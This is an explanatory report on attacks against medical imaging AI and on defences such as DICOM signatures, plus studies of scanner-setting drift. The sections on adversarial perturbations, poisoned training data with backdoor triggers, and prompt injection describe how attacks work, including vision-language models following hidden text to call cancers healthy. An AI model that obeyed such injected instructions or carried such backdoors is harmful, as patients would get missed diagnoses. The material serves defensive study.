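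Software may detect fake scans better than people do. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a detector that outperformed human experts on several types of scan, after its developers built a dataset with 12 image generators. However, an attacker may use a generator that the detector's makers never saw. *HexMIL* (2026) identifies unfamiliar generators as a continuing weakness of medical detectors and proposes a new detector for altered CT scans, with tests on generators outside its training data. A digital signature avoids this problem because it exposes any later change to a signed file, whatever tool made the change.

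### Small changes aimed at the model

Some attacks leave the radiologist's reading alone and change only the model's. An adversarial perturbation is a small, calculated change to an image that makes a model give the wrong output. Write $x$ for the scan, $y$ for the correct answer, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

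where $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The condition means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.004, each pixel can move by about one grey level out of 256, which nobody would see.

Such a small change can matter because a model combines a great many pixels. Take a simple model that multiplies each of a million pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If the attacker nudges every pixel by 0.004 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by

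$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.004 = 4.$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds of disease, this change lowers the predicted probability from 90% to about 14%. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.004, because its positive and negative effects on the score largely cancel. A model can therefore perform well on scans from a noisy scanner and still fail under attack.

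An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the model's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones. An attacker without a copy must either develop the attack on a similar model and hope that it works on the target, or send the target many queries and learn from its answers.

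In 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in medicine with work on research models. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, credits them with the first systematic account of such attacks across several areas of medical AI, including radiology. In Eniolade's summary, the attacker had partial knowledge of the model and its data, and made changes too small for a clinician to see. The attacker also had a financial motive, since an altered input could lead a model to approve a fraudulent insurance claim.

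Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, dropped the limit on how much each pixel could change. They redrew each X-ray with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to make images by removing noise. They then adjusted the generator's text input until a classifier gave the wrong answer, while trying to keep the picture close to the original. The attacker needed the classifier's gradients, which in practice means a copy of the model. The targets were research classifiers built on three standard designs, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet.

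Pal and colleagues measured the attack's effect with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For classifiers that covered several diseases at once, the attack reduced AUROC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. These may be worst-case figures, because the method keeps the successful attacks for evaluation.

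A manufacturer that tests a product only against older attacks can mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one. PGD, an older attack, reduced ResNet's AUROC for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, only from 0.76 to 0.75, while the diffusion attack reduced it to 0.56.

The researchers also tried four defences. Smoothing and JPEG compression remove fine detail before the model receives the image. Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set. The baseline matches the multi-disease EfficientNet classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.799 on untouched images. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

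| Defence | AUROC under the diffusion attack | Share of the lost AUROC recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.458 | 4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.465 | 6% |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.494 | 14% |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.536 | 26% |

Even the best defence left the model only slightly better than guessing.

A clinician compared the attacked images with the originals and found that the diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of images in the atelectasis test but only 73.8% in the test with several diseases. In about a quarter of the images in the second test, the attack had changed the visible evidence of disease as well as the model's response. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment and want more radiologists to repeat it.

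An invisible change that affects only the AI may do little harm if a radiologist reads every scan promptly and carefully, but it could do much more harm if the AI sets the reading order.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker who can't alter a hospital's scans may still poison the model's training data with false examples. The aim is often to plant a backdoor by adding images that share a trigger, such as a small mark, and carry the wrong label. The trained model works normally except on images with the trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the test images don't contain the trigger.

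Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and then drew up attack scenarios for healthcare. The review and the scenarios deserve very different levels of trust.

The measured success rates for backdoor attacks come from laboratory tests on research models. The attackers could add training examples but had no access to the model's code. In convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, 100 to 500 poisoned images made the backdoor work on 70% to 95% of inputs containing the trigger. In vision transformers, a newer type, 200 to 400 poisoned images produced success rates of 65% to 85%. Most of the tests used standard collections of everyday photographs, although some used medical images.

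Abtahi and colleagues stress that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned images, not their share of the training set. About the same number worked with 10,000 training images as with a million. They attribute this to repetition. If training passes over the data three to five times, 250 poisoned images give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the model also processes the clean images three to five times. Part of the explanation is probably that the clean images don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict the false examples. This limits how far the finding extends. If an attacker wants a model to miss pneumonia in all older women, for example, every correctly labelled X-ray of an older woman with pneumonia contradicts the false examples, and a few hundred of them may not be enough for the attack to succeed.

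The paper's radiology scenario has this weakness. In it, an insider uses access to the PACS to slip 250 to 300 poisoned images into a training set of a million, so that a pneumonia detector misses the disease in certain demographic groups. The paper estimates that the hospital would need 6 to 12 months to notice, partly because the errors would resemble known inequalities in care. The scenario also assumes that the model keeps retraining on the hospital's scans. A locked model doesn't, although its maker may collect scans from hospitals to train the next version.

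A supply-chain attack is more plausible. Someone at a vendor plants a backdoor in a pretrained model, and the backdoor survives when other organisations adapt the model for their own use. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that 50 to 200 institutions could be affected. Locking the model would preserve the backdoor, and a daily check of the model file would not detect it because the file would match what the vendor supplied. Abtahi and colleagues propose looking for the backdoor by comparing the model's outputs with those of models from other vendors, but they have not tested this.

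As they state, all eight of their scenarios are projections, not documented incidents. The detection times and numbers of affected hospitals are expert estimates.

### Instructions hidden in images and text

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words, can follow written instructions, unlike a conventional nodule detector, which turns pixels into scores. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, placing an instruction in the material the model is meant to analyse so that the model treats it as a request from the user.

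In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on four general-purpose models. They collected 18 images with obvious, confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound images of the liver, and asked each model to describe them. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the written prompt, in the image or in the image before it. The attack required altering the input but did not require access to the model's internal workings.

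| Model | Cancers missed without an injection | Cancers missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Tiny or faint text that a person would easily overlook worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint text was less effective against the two Claude models.

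Even without an attack, the models missed 17% to 41% of obvious cancers (middle column), so they aren't fit to diagnose patients. They did follow the hidden instruction, but the rates may be quite different for a product designed and tested for radiology.

Clusmann and colleagues tried two defences. They instructed the model to answer ethically, and they had a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation. For three of the four models, neither defence worked, alone or combined. The ethical instruction did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the share of successful injections from 64.8% to 27.8%. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) points out that the second copy processes the same image as the first, so it is exposed to the same hidden text.

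Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four general-purpose models on 100 clips of surgical video. They assumed an attacker who could alter the signal between the camera unit and the model. When false text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

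The false text could also make a model report findings that were not there. In clips without bleeding, a message saying there was bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step made Qwen more resistant but made o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, more vulnerable. The bleeding tests used only ten clips of each kind, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

*When Background Matters* (2026) gives further examples of altered inputs that cause models, including GPT-5, to misdiagnose scans such as mammograms and chest X-rays. These examples show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

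Attackers could also hide instructions in documents or DICOM metadata. Clusmann and colleagues placed injections in the written prompt, which resemble an instruction hidden in a referral letter or an old report. They list metadata as a possible carrier but didn't test it. The risk depends on how the hospital connects its systems. If software that drafts reports copies the study description into its prompt, the model will receive whatever someone typed in that field. The software's maker can reduce the risk by passing on only the fields the model needs and rejecting unexpected values.

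An attacker may not have to enter the hospital's network. Clusmann and colleagues note that many scans come from outside providers, sometimes on an unprotected disc, and that a malicious browser extension could alter a prompt on its way to an online model.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a wrong diagnosis caused by someone altering a patient's scan during real care or attacking a clinical imaging model. The closest to a real attack is the hospital test by Mirsky and colleagues, who had permission and scanned a dummy. They also cite a demonstration by a researcher at the security company McAfee, who showed how to view and modify a patient's scan through an exposed web portal.

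Break-ins to hospital systems are well documented, as Rahi and colleagues' records show. Criminals usually steal data or lock systems for ransom, and neither requires any knowledge of radiology. This may be a good reason to think forged scans are rare.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though. If an attacker removed a tumour from a scan, the late diagnosis would look like an ordinary miss, and the hospital would have little reason to compare the archived file with what the scanner produced. A digital signature would make that comparison easy, and the DICOM standard has a field for one, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS that used it.

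Insurance fraud is perhaps the most plausible motive. Mirsky and colleagues describe a person who fakes a car accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan. The forger gains directly, and no other patient is harmed. The researchers expect small clinics to be much easier targets than hospitals. An insurer that receives only a copy of the scan has no original to check it against.

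## Signing scans and AI outputs

An insurer that receives only a copy of a scan can still detect a forgery if the scanner signed the original. A digital signature is a value that the scanner computes from the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. *Reversible Region of Non-Interest (RONI) Watermarking for Authentication of DICOM Images* (2011) takes this idea from the "trustworthy camera", which signs each picture with a built-in chip, and mentions insurance claims as one use.

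### Hashes and keys

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash whether the file holds a single X-ray or a 500-slice CT. Changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a scan without changing its SHA-256 hash.

*Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes how research archives use hashes. The archive computes each file's hash at upload, stores it in a database and recalculates it from time to time. A mismatch means the file has changed, perhaps because a disk is failing. An intruder who can write to both the archive and the database can alter a scan and replace its stored hash, so hashes alone won't reveal the tampering.

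A signature prevents this because only the holder of the private key can make a valid one. In RSA, the method in the current DICOM standard, the private key is a number $d$ and the public key is a pair of numbers, $n$ and $e$. The signer turns the hash $h$ into a signature $s$, and the verifier reverses the calculation:

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad h = s^{e} \bmod n,$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$.

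Take the toy keys $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$. If a scan's hash is 4, its signature is $4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$. The verifier calculates $16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$, which matches. If someone edits the scan and its hash becomes 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. A forger who wants a valid signature for 5 needs $d$, and can work it out from the factors of $n$. That is easy for 33 but far beyond today's computers when $n$ has more than 900 digits. (Real systems also pad the hash to the length of $n$ before signing.)

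The verifier also has to confirm whose public key it is using. It does this with a certificate, a small file that contains the public key, its owner's name and an expiry date. An organisation called a certification authority checks the owner's identity and then signs the certificate.

### Signing a scan

For a CT scan, the process would work as follows.

1. The scanner hashes the pixels and a chosen set of metadata fields.
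2. It signs the hash and writes the signature, the list of signed fields and its certificate into the file's header.
3. The PACS checks the signature when the scan arrives.
4. The AI server checks it again before running the model, and the viewing software checks it before showing the scan to the radiologist.

The later checks matter because an intruder may alter the scan after it reaches the PACS. Each check should also confirm that the certificate is current and comes from an authority the hospital trusts.

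Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) point out in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* that an attacker can also delete the signature. The altered scan then looks like one from a scanner that doesn't sign. The hospital can list the scanners that sign and treat any unsigned scan from them as a failure. But the attacker could relabel the scan as coming from an older scanner that doesn't sign, so this rule is fully reliable only once every scanner signs.

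### What the DICOM standard covers

DICOM has included signatures since 2001. NEMA, the American manufacturers' association that publishes the standard, sets out the most relevant rules for scanners in the Creator profile of *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024). A scanner that supports the profile may sign every image but doesn't have to. If it signs, the signature must cover the pixels, the details of the equipment, the creation time if present, and the unique identifiers of the image, series and study.

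The list of fields that a scanner must sign omits the patient's name and hospital number. If a scanner signs only the required fields, someone could move a scan into another patient's record without invalidating the signature. In the older CT format, which stores each slice as a separate file, the list also omits slice thickness. An attacker could edit that field to make the AI server reject the scan, and the signature would still be valid. The profile allows a scanner to sign more fields, so a hospital should ask the scanner's maker to include every field that identifies the patient or affects the AI.

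Under the Authorization profile in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), a technician or physician who approves an image can sign the pixels and the fields the software displayed, which records what that person saw. Under the Structured Report profile, the signature covers a report's contents and its references to the images it is based on.

The 2026 edition of the standard still allows MD5 and SHA-1, two old hash functions for which researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash. Someone who controls a file before it is signed could exploit this by preparing two versions that share one signature. This weakness doesn't help an attacker alter a scan that a scanner has already signed.

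*Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft of new profiles for the committee that maintains DICOM. It drops the old hash functions for new signatures, requires longer RSA keys and adds a newer family of signatures based on elliptic curves. It also replaces the current certificate format, which most certification authorities and software libraries no longer support. The committee had not decided how products should handle signatures made under the old rules.

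David Clunie, who edits the DICOM standard, doubts that hospitals need these measures. In his slides, *Medical Image Integrity Issues*, he writes that people usually consider reliable transport and storage sufficient, and he calls integrity checks such as hashes and signatures "unusual, unnecessary, expensive". He also warns that many attacks come from insiders, and reliable transport does little to stop an insider with a valid login.

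### Harmless changes that break a signature

Hospitals alter image files all the time for good reasons, and a signature check can't distinguish a good reason from a bad one.

Lossy compression changes pixel values, so it breaks any signature that covers the pixels. Lossless compression keeps every value, but the signature can still fail. Zhang and colleagues note that software may divide compressed pixel data into different fragments, which changes the bytes without changing the picture. A scanner can avoid this by signing the uncompressed pixels, as long as the verifier decompresses the file before checking it.

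If a radiographer scans Mrs Jones under Mrs Smith's name, staff have to correct the name in the scan's metadata. The correction invalidates any signature that covers the name.

**De-identification.** Before a hospital shares scans for research, it removes information that could identify patients. DICOM's instructions for doing this cover about 350 fields, according to Eichelberg and colleagues. De-identification software normally replaces the unique identifiers. Every Creator signature covers these identifiers, so replacing them invalidates the original signature.

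One response is to sign different fields separately. DICOM allows several signatures in one file, so a scanner could use one for the pixels and another for the patient's details. When staff correct the patient's name, the second signature becomes invalid, but the first still proves that the pixels have not changed. The correction software can then sign the new details with its own key.

The other response is to verify the file, change it and re-sign it. Under NEMA's rule, systems that pass scans on remove signatures that may have become invalid and make new ones for the fields they were able to verify on arrival. The new signature comes from the forwarding system, so the recipient has to trust that system as well as the scanner. Keeping the original file lets someone check the forwarding system's work later.

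A hospital can also choose an archive that follows DICOM's stricter bit-preserving profile and returns every field exactly as it received it. The archive may still add fields that no signature covers, so a body-composition tool could write a patient's height into the metadata.

### Encryption and watermarks

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts a connection between two machines and detects changes to data in transit. Properly configured, it would have prevented the network tap in the CT-GAN experiment from reading or altering scans. But TLS protection ends when the scan arrives, and nothing in the decrypted file shows whether somebody edits it later. A signature stays with the file and can reveal such edits, but it doesn't hide the file's contents, so a hospital needs both TLS and signatures.

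A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. A "fragile" watermark breaks when someone edits the image, which exposes the change. Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures, but they slightly degrade the picture. Designers try to avoid this by making the watermark reversible or hiding it in the background, away from the anatomy. Eichelberg and colleagues add that no standard for medical watermarks exists, and that a model trained on both marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks, and recommend signing at the scanner as the best way to detect their own attack.

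### Signing the AI's output

A radiologist who sees "no nodules" on the screen needs to know that the AI server produced this result, from this scan, with the approved version of the model. The server can provide evidence of this by signing a record like the one below, which has invented values and shortened hashes.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hash of the input scan | 7c1e…a94f |
| Check of the scan's own signature | Valid, CT scanner 3 |
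| Model and version | Lung nodule detector 4.2.1 |
| Hash of the model file | e03b…51d8 |
| Settings | Alert threshold 0.60, minimum diameter 6 mm |
| Result | One nodule, right upper lobe, 9 mm, score 0.83 |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Signer | AI server 1 |
| Signature over all the fields above | 5fd2…0c67 |

The input hash prevents an attacker from copying a genuine "no nodules" record from one patient to another, because the hash would not match the second patient's scan. The record also includes the settings because an intruder or a careless engineer could raise the alert threshold without changing the model file.

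DICOM already supports much of this. The Creator profile covers masks and other image outputs, and a structured report can carry hashes of the images it refers to. However, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* explains that successive signatures by different readers are difficult to support in one document, and suggests a separate document for each reader. The AI server and the radiologist could likewise sign separate reports instead of a combined one.

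The maker should also sign the model file, its settings and the software around it, and the server should verify the signatures each time it loads the model. If an intruder swaps the file, the server then reports an error instead of running a model that could miss cancers for months. The server should also keep a list of versions the hospital has approved and load only those, since an intruder could otherwise install an old, faulty version whose signature is still valid. Like a daily file check, a signature won't reveal a backdoor added at the vendor before signing.

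An audit log records who opened, changed or sent each file. Its weakness is that an intruder may edit the log as well. One defence is to chain the entries, so that each hash also covers the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data. Deleting an entry changes every later hash. Someone with full control of the server could recalculate the whole chain, so the hospital should regularly sign the latest hash and store a copy on another machine.

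Some researchers propose using a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption with image-specific post-quantum key management* combines one with compression and encryption. Clunie lists blockchain among the "purported panaceas" to beware of. A hospital that only needs to check its own records can use a signed log, which is simpler.

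### Four cases

Consider a hospital where the CT scanner signs every scan and both the AI server and the viewer check signatures.

Suppose an intruder with a stolen PACS login paints over a lung nodule after the scanner has signed the scan. The scan's hash no longer matches the signed one, so the AI server rejects the file and the viewer warns the radiologist, however realistic the forgery is. The hospital would miss the attack if it checked the signature only when the scan first arrived.

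A signature reveals only changes made after signing. If malware on the scanner's own workstation removes the nodule before then, the scanner signs the forgery and every later check passes. Mirsky and colleagues put their device on the cable between the workstation and the PACS, so a signature from the workstation would have exposed any change the device made. A separate signing box between their device and the PACS would have signed the altered scan.

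A thief who copies the scanner's private key can alter scans and sign them again. The altered scans pass the checks until somebody discovers the theft and revokes the certificate. The hospital then has to work out which earlier signatures it can trust. The thief can backdate a DICOM signature, because the signer sets the date inside it. A certified timestamp helps because an outside service signs it on receiving the hash, so the thief can't obtain one with an earlier date. Giving each scanner its own key limits the damage to one machine, and keeping the key in a chip that never releases it makes copying much harder.

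In the last case, there is no attack. The scanner signs an authentic scan and the checks pass, but the model misses a 9 mm cancer because a new scanner setting has blurred it. Signatures don't detect this or any other case of drift, or a wrong objective. A signed output record does make the miss easier to investigate, because the hospital can rerun the same model version on exactly the same input.

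### Exposed servers

Many imaging servers lack protections much more basic than signatures. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, by Huq and Alves of the security company Trend Micro, reports 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries that anyone could reach from the internet. Huq and Alves used data from November and December 2025 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They counted only servers that gave a valid DICOM response and tried to filter out decoys.

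Only five servers (0.14%) used the port reserved for DICOM over TLS. Huq and Alves acknowledge that others may run TLS on a different port, so the share using TLS could be higher.

They also report that 99.56% accepted connections without validating "AE titles", the names that DICOM machines use to identify themselves. A machine that opens a connection gives its own title and the title of the server it is calling. The researchers observed that servers accepted a default value, "ANY-SCP", as the server's title, and inferred that the servers don't check the caller's title either. This is plausible, since Shodan wasn't a known client of these servers, but they didn't test it separately. A title is also only a name, not a password, so an attacker who learns an accepted title can use it.

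The figures cover only servers left open to the internet, so they don't show what share of hospitals use TLS. Huq and Alves didn't connect to the servers, so they can't say how many held real patients' scans. Trend Micro has a commercial interest in the results, and the report ends by recommending the company's products.

Other scans also found many exposed servers. The security firm Aplite (2023) found 3,806 reachable servers, of which 1,129 leaked more than 59 million patient records. BornCity's *DICOM protocol*, a blog post about the same research, reports that only 128 servers had effective access control. The post describes this as less than 1%, but 128 out of 3,806 is about 3%. In 2026, Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* reported more than 30 British systems that answered on the standard DICOM port. Rapid7 did not try to open any records.

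Aplite and Rapid7 also sell security services. Evidence from less commercial sources is older. Eichelberg and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Stites and Pianykh in a radiology journal and a 2019 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Both found hundreds of exposed archives. None of these counts measures how many hospitals sign their scans.

### Who supports signatures

Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "very few" scanners could sign images or encrypt connections, which is a judgement rather than a count but is the best answer available. They say hospitals don't ask for signatures because most of their equipment can't use them, and manufacturers don't add the feature because hospitals don't ask for it.

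DCMTK, a free DICOM toolkit, already includes code for the Creator profile, so a lack of software isn't the obstacle to signing. Huq and Alves found some version of DCMTK on 44% of the exposed servers, though a product that contains the toolkit may not offer signing to its users.

A hospital can check whether its equipment supports digital signatures by reading the conformance statement that comes with every DICOM product. The template in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2026c* (2026) has a section where the maker must list the signature profiles the product supports or write "N/A". For an archive, the hospital should also check when it preserves, verifies or replaces signatures, which NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2022a* (2022) requires makers to declare.

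Speed is unlikely to be a serious problem either. A 500-slice CT with 512 × 512 pixels per slice and two bytes per pixel is about 262 MB. If the scanner's computer hashes 250 MB a second and creates each signature in 3 milliseconds, signing every slice takes about two and a half seconds. These speeds are assumptions, and an old scanner's computer could be slower.

### The case for signing at the scanner

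The scanner is the earliest practical place to sign a scan, so a signature made there protects the scan from then on. An insurer can also check the signature, as can a second hospital that receives the scan on a disc.

Key management is probably the most serious objection to signing. Each scanner, archive and AI server needs keys, certificates and a list of whom to trust. Certificates expire, so they have to be renewed automatically on machines from many makers, and Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for doing this in a PACS. Signatures also typically last only a few years, while hospitals may keep scans for decades. Re-signing a large archive is impractical, so the hospital would need certified timestamps and have to renew those too.

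Old equipment is easier to deal with. Eichelberg and colleagues describe a proposal for a very small computer next to the scanner that signs each image and forwards it to the archive. The signature protects the image from then on, but not on the short link between the scanner and the computer.

Hospitals also need to decide what to do when a check fails. Suppose a hospital makes 200,000 scans a year and software re-encodes 0.5% of them in a way that breaks the signature. Staff would see 1,000 warnings a year, possibly none of them caused by forgery, and would soon learn to ignore them. Blocking every scan that fails the check could delay treatment for a stroke. A sensible rule would be to show the scan with a warning, withhold the AI result and have someone compare the file with the copy on the scanner, if the scanner still has one. The hospital should first run the checks silently for a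 few months to find and fix the software that breaks signatures.

The last objection, that few attacks are known, is a good reason not to replace working scanners just to get signatures. It is a weaker reason to buy new scanners without signing, since including it may add little to the price. Hospitals could start by signing AI outputs and model files, which involves only a few servers and keys, then add scans that leave the building, and require signing in new scanners as old ones wear out. Once scanners sign their scans, a hospital can count how often scans change without explanation and use that count in its threat model instead of a guess.

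## Studies of scanner settings and standard protocols

A model can misread a scan that the scanner signed correctly, because pixel values depend on how staff and software made the image as well as on the patient's body. To measure how much the imaging process matters, researchers have varied one setting at a time, run one model on several makes of scanner, and compared a model's results before and after an equipment change.

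### How settings change pixels

CT pixel values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Lung is about −850 HU and a solid nodule is about 40 HU.

Each pixel averages the tissue through the depth of its slice. If a 3 mm nodule lies inside a 5 mm slice, the pixel at its centre has the value

$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times (-850) = -316.$$

The solid nodule now looks like a hazy one, which doctors follow up differently. With 1 mm slices, at least one slice passes through nothing but nodule, so its central pixel stays at 40.

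The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the scanner's computer applies when it turns X-ray measurements into an image. A smooth kernel suppresses noise and softens edges, and a sharp kernel does the reverse. A crude sharp kernel might add to each pixel $x_i$ half the difference between it and the average of its two neighbours:

$$x_i' = x_i + 0.5\left(x_i - \frac{x_{i-1} + x_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

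A pixel at the edge of the nodule has lung on one side and nodule on the other, so its value rises from 40 to 262.5 HU. That value is more typical of calcium than of soft tissue, although the nodule contains no calcium.

A lower dose uses fewer X-rays and makes the image grainier. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the noise. Contrast timing changes how bright the blood vessels look, as in the Dublin scans. On mammograms and other plain X-rays, the manufacturer's software also sets a brightness curve and sharpens the edges before anyone sees the image.

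A model can respond to any of these changes. Its score is $f(g(p, a))$, where $p$ is the patient, $a$ the settings, $g$ the imaging process and $f$ the locked model, so changing $a$ can change the score even when $p$ stays the same. The effect on patients depends on the threshold. In screening, nearly everyone is healthy, so a small rise in all the scores can push many healthy people over the threshold.

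### One setting at a time

A phantom is a model of the body that staff can scan repeatedly without exposing anyone to radiation. In *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) put artificial nodules 3 to 12 mm wide in a chest phantom and scanned it at six doses. They reconstructed each scan in four ways and ran a commercial Fujifilm nodule detector on the results.

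At the highest dose, the detector found 84.5% of the nodules it was designed to find, both with filtered back projection, the classical method, and with a newer method that uses a neural network to remove noise. At the lowest dose, about a fiftieth of the highest, it found 75% with the neural network and none with filtered back projection. Two radiologists could still see 62.5% of all nodules on those noisy images, although they knew where to look. The detector searches only the area it recognises as lung, and noise could stop it from recognising the lung.

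The failed scans met the input requirements that Tsuchiya and colleagues list for the product, including thin slices, no contrast and a lung kernel. The list doesn't include dose or reconstruction method. A hospital that checked only the listed settings would have had no reason to expect the failure.

*Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT* points out, however, that uniform phantoms do not reproduce the complexity of real anatomy, patient movement or variation in body size.

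Researchers can avoid this problem without scanning anyone twice, because they can reconstruct many images from one set of raw CT measurements. *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques* describes nine versions of each of 100 patients' chest scans, made with three reconstruction kernels at each of three doses (the full dose and two simulated lower doses).

*Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product from Coreline Soft on 300 lung-screening scans, each in four versions. The software had to identify scans with a "risk-dominant" nodule, meaning one with a solid part large enough to guide the patient's follow-up. Two radiologists had agreed that 111 of the scans had one.

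| Reconstruction | Scans the AI flagged, of 300 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-soft kernel, 1 mm slices | 110 | 77.5% | 87.3% |
| Sharp kernel, 1 mm slices | 52 | 31.5% | 91.0% |
| Soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 110 | 74.8% | 85.7% |
| Medium-soft kernel, 2 mm slices | 111 | 74.8% | 85.2% |

With the sharp kernel, the software still detected 82% of the radiologists' nodules, against 87% with the medium-soft one. But it then mislabelled solid nodules as calcified, and calcified nodules don't count as risk-dominant. This error accounted for 58 of the 76 scans it missed. The exaggerated edges in the calculation above are a likely reason for the mislabelling, but Mao and colleagues didn't test the mechanism.

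The radiologists judged nodule type on the medium-soft images, which may favour that kernel in the comparison. The study also had no biopsy results, so it measured agreement with radiologists rather than cancers found. Slice thickness made little difference, but the study compared only 1 mm with 2 mm, and thicker slices could matter more.

### One model on several scanners

Scanners from different manufacturers differ in more than kernels and doses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*) trained a research model to find breast cancer on mammograms. They set its threshold where sensitivity equalled specificity on British images from Hologic machines, then ran it on images from three other manufacturers' machines.

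The model's AUROC stayed about the same because it still ranked images with cancer above healthy ones about as well as before. But its scores as a whole shifted on every new make of machine, so the threshold no longer worked as intended, and sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions. A hospital that compared only AUROC between sites would have missed this.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model on past scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The model would have recalled for more tests 6.3% of women scanned on the Hologic Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions.

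In both studies, each machine scanned a different group of women, so some of the gap could come from differences in age, breast density or disease. Pathologists can avoid this problem by scanning the same glass slide on several scanners, but repeating mammograms on several machines would expose women to extra radiation for no benefit to them.

### Before and after an equipment change

An upgrade to a working machine allows a cleaner comparison, since the clinic, its staff and the women it invites stay much the same. The best-known case comes from NHS Grampian's breast screening service in Scotland, between 2016 and 2019. Kheiron Medical Technologies later ran its commercial tool, Mia, on 55,916 stored screening examinations from those years, and University of Aberdeen researchers evaluated the results.

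The service used five Selenia Dimensions machines, a model on which Kheiron had not evaluated Mia. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service recalled 5.0%. Kheiron then used local data to calculate a higher threshold, but Mia's recall rate also differed between versions of the machines' software. It was 8.3% to 13.2% a month on images from version 1.7 and 23.8% to 38.6% on images from version 1.8. Mia had not changed between the two versions, and the first human reader's recall rate had changed little, from 3.8% to 6.9% a month before the upgrade to 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

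The timing is convincing evidence that the upgrades caused the rise in recalls. Engineers upgraded four of the machines on different dates, and each machine's recall rate jumped when it was upgraded. A change in the women coming for screening would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time.

Kheiron fixed the problem with two thresholds, 0.27 for images made before the upgrade and 0.43 for later ones. On the examinations not used for setting thresholds, Mia would then have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 277 of 303 cancers. The first reader recalled 5.4% and caught 261. But Kheiron needed thousands of past examinations with known outcomes, including 35 extra cancers from after the upgrade, which no clinic has in the week an engineer installs new software.

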